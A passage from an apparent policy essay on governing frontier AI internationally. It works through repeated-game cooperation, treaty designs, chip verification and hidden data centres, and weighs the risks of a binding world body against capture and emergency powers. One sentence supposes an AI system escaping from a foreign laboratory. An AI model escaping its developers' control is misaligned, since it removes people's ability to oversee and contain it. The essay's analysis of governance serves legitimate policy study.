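Slow detection does similar damage. If the rival takes k rounds to notice, the cheater collects 9 each round until then, and d to the power k must be at least 0.51. That requires a d of 0.71 for a two-round delay and 0.84 for a four-round delay.

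In *The Possibility of Cooperation* (1987), the British political theorist Michael Taylor used repeated games to argue, against Hobbes, that people who expect to keep dealing with each other can restrain themselves on condition that enough others do. He added that a government that enforces this restraint may weaken their habit of cooperating. He accepted that cooperation becomes fragile in large groups, where people find it harder to watch each other. AI is a fairly favourable case in that respect, as long as only a few states can carry out the largest training runs.

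Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist, studied communities that managed shared resources without an outside ruler. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule of 1517 let villagers graze only as many cows on the common pasture as they could feed through the winter. She found that lasting arrangements tended to have clear boundaries, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started small and rose with repeated offences. The rules were binding, but the users made and policed them themselves. Small first penalties make sense when one extra cow does little harm, but a state that gained a decisive lead from one secret training run would have no need to break the rules again.

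### Agreements without a ruler

Several instruments fall short of a body that can command states, and some of them still put pressure on states that stay out.

| Instrument | Game it helps to solve | Pressure on non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance contract, or treaty with an entry threshold | assurance game; in a prisoner's dilemma, the decision to join but not the temptation to cheat later | none |
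| Ban on trade in the regulated goods | prisoner's dilemma, if access to the goods is worth more than racing | yes |
| General tariff on outsiders | prisoner's dilemma, which it can turn into an assurance game | yes |
| Peer review | pure coordination and assurance | some, through reputation |
| Mutual verification | assurance game, and a repeated prisoner's dilemma if detection is quick | none |

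Schmidtz's contract, which takes effect only if everyone signs, belongs in the top row. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, illustrates it with a town that must build a six-foot dike before a flood. A townsman who works alone loses 100, because a low dike is useless. If everyone works, each gains 900, but someone who stays home while the others work gains 950. The mayor can remove the risk of wasted effort by promising to start only if enough people turn up. He can also remove the temptation to stay home, but only by making the start depend on everyone turning up.

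Each party may still refuse to sign because it expects the others to refuse. Tabarrok proposes that an entrepreneur pay the signers if the contract fails, which makes signing the best choice whatever the others do. A rich foundation could make this offer to states considering a cap, but a state that expected to lose from the cap would still turn it down. The contract can also fail because the entrepreneur doesn't know how much each person values the good. If each person's valuation could lie anywhere between zero and one, a profit-seeking entrepreneur dealing with a large group should require about half its members to sign, and would get enough signatures only about half the time. For a good that needs all ten of ten parties to sign, the same formulas give a success rate of about 39%.

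Treaties often use a weaker version of this contract. To take effect, the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases needed ratification by 55 states, including industrial countries with at least 55% of that group's 1990 emissions. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests names 44 states that must all ratify it, and thirty years later it is still not in force. If a cap took effect only after both the United States and China had joined, neither would have to restrain itself alone, but either could block the cap forever.

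The Montreal Protocol went further by restricting trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with states outside it. It exempted non-parties that could show they kept to its limits, so the pressure fell on conduct more than on membership. An AI treaty could restrict trade in advanced chips and the machines that make them in the same way. The economist William Nordhaus proposed in 2015 that a club of states with a common carbon price should put a uniform tariff on all imports from outsiders. Suppose staying out of such a club for AI is worth 3 to a state, and each member's tariff costs an outsider 0.5. A state is then better off joining only if the club has at least seven other members, so the founders face an assurance game. The tariff would also fall as heavily on outsiders that follow the club's rules as on free riders, and it would hurt large economies less than small ones.

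States can coordinate without a treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses a suggestion by Lennart Heim and colleagues to copy the Financial Action Task Force, whose members agree on standards against money laundering and review one another's compliance. The task force also publishes a list of countries with serious failings, which makes banks wary of them, so an informal arrangement can put considerable pressure on non-members.

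### What inspectors could find

Nearly all of these instruments need a way to tell who is complying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how states use thousands of AI chips over several months. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others rely on people, through whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. States could set up whistleblower programmes fairly soon, though nobody knows how well these would work if the people helping a state cheat were loyal to it. Baker and colleagues expect that states will still be able to evade the technical methods until engineers have built and tested much more of the equipment.

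All this helps mainly with data centres inspectors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that hidden ones are the weak point. Satellites reliably detect facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because their cooling equipment is unusual for buildings of that size. In one test, an image classifier found every facility above that level and missed all four below it. A site with 100 H100s fits in a shipping container.

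Researchers have traced about 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips, measured in H100 equivalents, to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that on the order of a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. They do not rule out that a state could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if it tried.

Those sizes matter for the cap because they determine how long a training run takes. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that. 10²⁶ operations would then take about nine and a half months on 10,000 chips and 29 days on 100,000. Better algorithms reduce the computing power that a dangerous model needs, so the cap would have to fall over time, and inspectors would have to find smaller sites. Tracking new chips is easier, because one Dutch company makes all the machines for the most advanced chip-printing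 method and three companies make the fastest memory. But a chip registry would do little about chips that went missing before it began.

### How long a verified agreement might last

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how likely detection must be to deter cheating in a prisoner's dilemma between a leader and a follower. In the example, each state gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it breaks out secretly and succeeds, and 1.0 if the other catches it in time and the race resumes. A 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter a breakout. That is encouraging, but at that rate a state that tried anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. A government that fears a breakout chiefly because it could be fatal would want a much higher chance of detection.

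The task also gets harder during the pause. The two states stop improving their models but go on installing chips, so a secret programme that starts later advances faster. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch the leader if it started such a programme at the beginning of the pause, and 5.7 months if it started two years later. In month 19, the monitoring needed to deter a secret programme begins to cost more than either state gains from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about month 32, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. These dates illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts, since Gan chose the payoffs and costs without evidence about what governments value.

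Gan's most awkward result is that if a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather stay paused than restart when it catches the follower cheating. The follower knows this, so the threat to restart cannot deter it. In the example, after about six months, safety research during the pause makes a race survivable enough for the threat to be credible, but the agreement then has only about four months left before monitoring becomes too expensive.

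Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, are more hopeful. Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning the race is worth W, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If a race causes a catastrophe with probability c, and the first state to defect would win with probability q if there were no catastrophe, the agreement is stable when W(1 − c)q < 1. With W at 1.5 and c at 10%, a state should defect only if it thinks its chance of winning, barring catastrophe, is above 74%. Few states would be that confident if defection were detected quickly.

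That figure depends heavily on assuming that losing to a rival is as bad as catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie call unrealistic. If losing is worth 0.5, the threshold falls to 61%. They also misstate the level of danger at which nobody should defect whatever the odds of winning. They give it as 1/W, but their inequality gives 1 − 1/W. With W at 1.5, the level is therefore one-third rather than two-thirds, which helps their case.

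### What a binding body would add

Enforcement could partly make up for weak monitoring. If other states in Gan's example also imposed a penalty worth 1 on any cheater they caught, the agreement would last until about month 30 instead of month 19, by the model's formulas. A standing body might impose such a penalty more reliably than a group of governments that had to agree on it each time, and it could also settle disputes about ambiguous evidence.

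However, the body would have no army, and its penalties would be tariffs, chip embargoes and the loss of cooperation, which states can impose without it. Premise 3 should therefore compare the weaker instruments with the body that states would actually create, which would rely on those instruments for most of its force. An inspectorate could also do much of what people want from such a body. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, inspects nuclear sites under agreements that states have accepted and leaves punishment to others.

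The premise that a binding body is needed is most convincing where cheating is hard to detect and might give the cheater a decisive advantage. But punishment after the fact would fail there too, so the body would need the power to prevent a forbidden training run. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that would refuse forbidden computations and accept new rules only if the participating states had signed them electronically, so no state could abandon the agreement overnight. Such control would address the hardest version of the problem, but it is also the kind of power people have most reason to fear.

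### Anarchy, despotism and the vulnerable world

Hobbes wanted a ruler over persons but did not call for one over kings. He wrote that kings face each other in the "posture of gladiators", with forts on their frontiers and spies abroad, but that in doing so they protect the industry of their subjects. A farmer behind a defended border can safely plant, trade and sue his neighbour, which he could not do without a government. This is a good reason to tolerate anarchy among states as long as the harm stays at the frontier. It is a much weaker reason when armies cannot keep a disaster out. If an AI system escaped from a laboratory abroad, the farmer's government might be no more able to protect him than he would be to protect himself.

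In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that laws lose force as a government extends its reach, and that a single world monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" before collapsing into anarchy. He conceded that reason seems to point towards a world republic, but since states did not want one, he proposed a league of free states with no power to coerce its members. A separate concern is that people could not escape a tyrannical world government by moving to another country.

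An AI body with inspectors and a cap would have far less power than a world monarchy. It would come closer to one if it controlled the chips themselves. Once hospitals, banks and armies depend on AI, whoever can switch off a country's computing power can coerce its government on any subject, whatever the treaty says about training runs.

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best case on the other side. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn beneficial and mixed ones, but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through some metal between two sheets of glass. Nobody knew in advance that a nuclear explosion would be so much harder to produce.

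Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its present condition, in which states cannot reliably police their people or solve global collective action problems, and people have every sort of motive. His examples include weapons that tempt great powers to strike first and technologies whose danger nobody sees until too late. In the second case, a holdout could sincerely believe a technology is safe and be wrong. If a technology of that kind exists, voluntary agreements will eventually fail, because one such mistake is enough to cause devastation.

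Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, and he admits that the surveillance and global governance that would protect a vulnerable world could also entrench a tyranny. His argument shows that we cannot rule out needing a powerful body. Whether we should build one depends on how the risks compare. Suppose it would cut the chance of catastrophe this century from 5% to 1% but bring a 3% chance of lasting tyranny. It is worth having if tyranny is less than one and a third times as bad as catastrophe, which many people would accept. A government that thinks the body would cut the chance of catastrophe only from 0.5% to 0.1%, with the same risk of tyranny, has more reason to oppose it, and should accept it only if tyranny is less than about 13% as bad as catastrophe.

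### Capture and mistakes

A more ordinary worry than tyranny is that the body would come to serve whoever understood it best. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, reports that the European Union set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, while analysts expected the largest cloud companies to invest $527 billion in 2026. An international agency would depend on the companies' knowledge at least as much as national regulators do, and fewer voters would be watching it.

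States, too, could capture the body. Aarne and Petrie point out that a coalition with enough votes might slow down a type of chip used mainly by one country, perhaps to force that country to share its technology. A state that helped to design the chips might leave a hidden weakness in them. If it later found a way round the rules, it could train whatever it liked while its rivals' chips remained restricted, and it could refuse to sign any update that would restore the balance.

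When one rule binds every country, its mistakes apply everywhere at once. In October 2001 a Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people linked to al-Qaeda, and every UN member had to freeze his assets. He could not see or answer the evidence. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the EU measure that applied the listing to him, and the committee removed him in 2012. If a single national agency had made the error, he could still have done business in other countries. A faulty rule built into the world's AI chips could stop useful work in every country on the same day, and there would be no unaffected country to compare against to find out what had gone wrong.

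### Emergency powers

A body that governments created in fear might be hard to dismantle. Two weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council passed a resolution with no expiry date that ordered all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets.

Mittiga (2021), in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, gives a reason to accept such powers. Mittiga argues that a government is legitimate only if it can keep its citizens safe, now and in the future. In normal times it must also use its power in ways acceptable to those it governs, which today usually means respecting democracy and individual rights. When these requirements conflict, which is rare, safety comes first. In this view, that is why many people accepted severe limits on movement during the COVID-19 pandemic. If climate change threatens safety as gravely and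 democratic procedures prevent an adequate response, authoritarian measures may be legitimate, or even required for legitimacy. Mittiga offers this as a warning and a reason to act before the crisis, not as praise for authoritarian rule.

The argument extends naturally to an AI body that overrides parliaments to prevent a catastrophe, but it assumes that authoritarian power would work better. Mittiga leaves that question to empirical research and cites some evidence that more deliberative democracies do better on the environment. The argument also requires someone to decide when an emergency exists. Mittiga raises a similar difficulty against Hobbes, who never made clear who could judge whether the sovereign was protecting people. The difficulty is greater here because governments disagree about whether AI threatens their safety at all.

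The philosopher Giorgio Agamben, whom Mittiga cites, argued in *State of Exception* that governments tend to turn emergency measures into ordinary methods of rule. Climate change makes this likely because it will last for generations, as will the knowledge of how to build dangerous AI. Even if Mittiga's argument succeeds, it establishes only legitimacy, not authority, because Mittiga takes no position on whether citizens must obey. The argument also concerns a government's duty to protect its own people, so an international body would need a further justification for overriding a government that thinks it is already protecting them.

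### Safeguards and what they give up

Designers can limit these dangers, but usually by weakening the power that was meant to prevent the catastrophe.

The simplest protection is a narrow remit, which Stilz also requires. But if the body may regulate only runs above 10²⁶ operations, better algorithms can allow dangerous work to be done below that threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* therefore proposes a draft treaty that also restricts research, including research that might undermine verification. Each such extension closes a gap but gives officials more power over what people may study. Aarne and Petrie suggest building a kind of bill of rights into the chips, guaranteeing that small computations could always run. The body would then be unable to stop any dangerous computation small enough to be covered by that guarantee.

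An expiry date stops emergency powers from lasting by default. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a five-year limit on computing power, with a possible two-year extension, while a new organisation works out when states could safely relax it. But a known end date lets developers spend the last year preparing to race. It also weakens cooperation between states, which in a repeated game depends on the end being uncertain. If both states know which round is the last, neither has a reason to restrain itself in that round, and so neither has a reason to do so in the round before. Chips would also accumulate while the limit was in force. If computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, states would have about a thousand times as much at the end of a five-year limit as at the start.

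Review by a court would have helped Kadi. A developer could ask judges to overturn an order to stop a run, and the judges would have to decide whether the run could continue in the meantime. With 100,000 chips the run could pass the cap in a month, so letting it continue might make the case pointless. Keeping it stopped would harm the developer and everyone who would have used the model if the order was mistaken. Keeping it stopped is better when the danger is plausible and the review is quick, but it lets the body harm a company for a while without having proved anything.

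Voting rules involve a similar trade-off. If every major state must agree to a new rule, none can use the body against the others, but the state most tolerant of risk sets the standard for all. A supermajority could overrule that state, so a major state would probably refuse to join without a veto. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for an international authority over atomic energy, would have abolished the veto on punishing violators, and the Soviet Union rejected it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that proposals for an international AI agency or monopoly face some of the same obstacles, though joint safety research might succeed even if those proposals fail.

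A right to leave comes closest to Kant's league. It protects a state from a body that has turned against it and makes joining less frightening. Finke proposes letting states leave on four months' notice in extraordinary events, partly because that is the fastest anyone has built a leading data centre. The record of such clauses is mixed. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003, but many states do not recognise the withdrawal. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002. The state most likely to leave an AI agreement is one that has come to think it can win. Notice gives the other states time to respond only if the departing state has not prepared in secret. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind, with as much computing power as the leader, could catch up in 4.4 months. Finke would drop the clause if every state able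 to build advanced AI had joined. Dropping it would make the agreement more secure but also more dangerous for its members.

### If nobody can build it

A binding international body may never be created. Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that preventive global rules are "nearly impossible", and that researchers are wrong to treat the obstacle as a coordination problem with a clever solution. The United States can regulate its own companies and needs little from other countries. Both leading powers guard the information that inspectors would have to see. Governments also keep revising their view of what AI is for, so terms they negotiate now may suit nobody in two years.

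Leicht expects narrow agreements in reaction to events, like the 1922 limits on warships, which the naval powers agreed to after Britain could no longer afford the arms race. Chatham House similarly calls binding coordination on many aspects of AI "close to impossible" at present, and thinks a crisis might change that, as the Chernobyl accident did for nuclear safety. Both assessments predate the autumn of 2026, when the heads of AI companies called for restraint. Those calls changed the debate more than they changed either government's position.

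Roussel and colleagues answer the pessimists by pointing to rising public and expert concern, which could make a moratorium serve each state's own interest. But they acknowledge that an agreement can be in every party's interest and still fail for practical reasons such as poor verification.

Infeasibility is only a limited objection to a binding body. Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so if no government could create the body, none is at fault for its absence. But "politically impossible" usually means that some powerful party refuses. The American philosopher David Estlund has argued that people still have a duty to be less selfish even if they cannot bring themselves to be. By the same reasoning, the United States cannot justify refusing to join on the grounds that the body would not work without US membership.

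The prediction matters more for what people should do next. Even if premise 3 is true and the weaker instruments are inadequate, those instruments may be the best anyone can get, and designing a world agency takes time away from other work. An ambitious scheme that is only partly adopted may also be worse than none, for instance if a cap bound careful states and let the most reckless one continue without limits.

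A crisis could make a binding body feasible just when it was least likely to be safe. Leicht compares such moments to the 1919 peace conference at Versailles, where leaders in a punitive mood pushed expert advice aside, and recommends preparing modest, separable measures in advance. The same advice applies to the safeguards, because governments are more likely to accept an expiry date or a right of appeal if the text is ready before an emergency than if someone has to argue for it during one.
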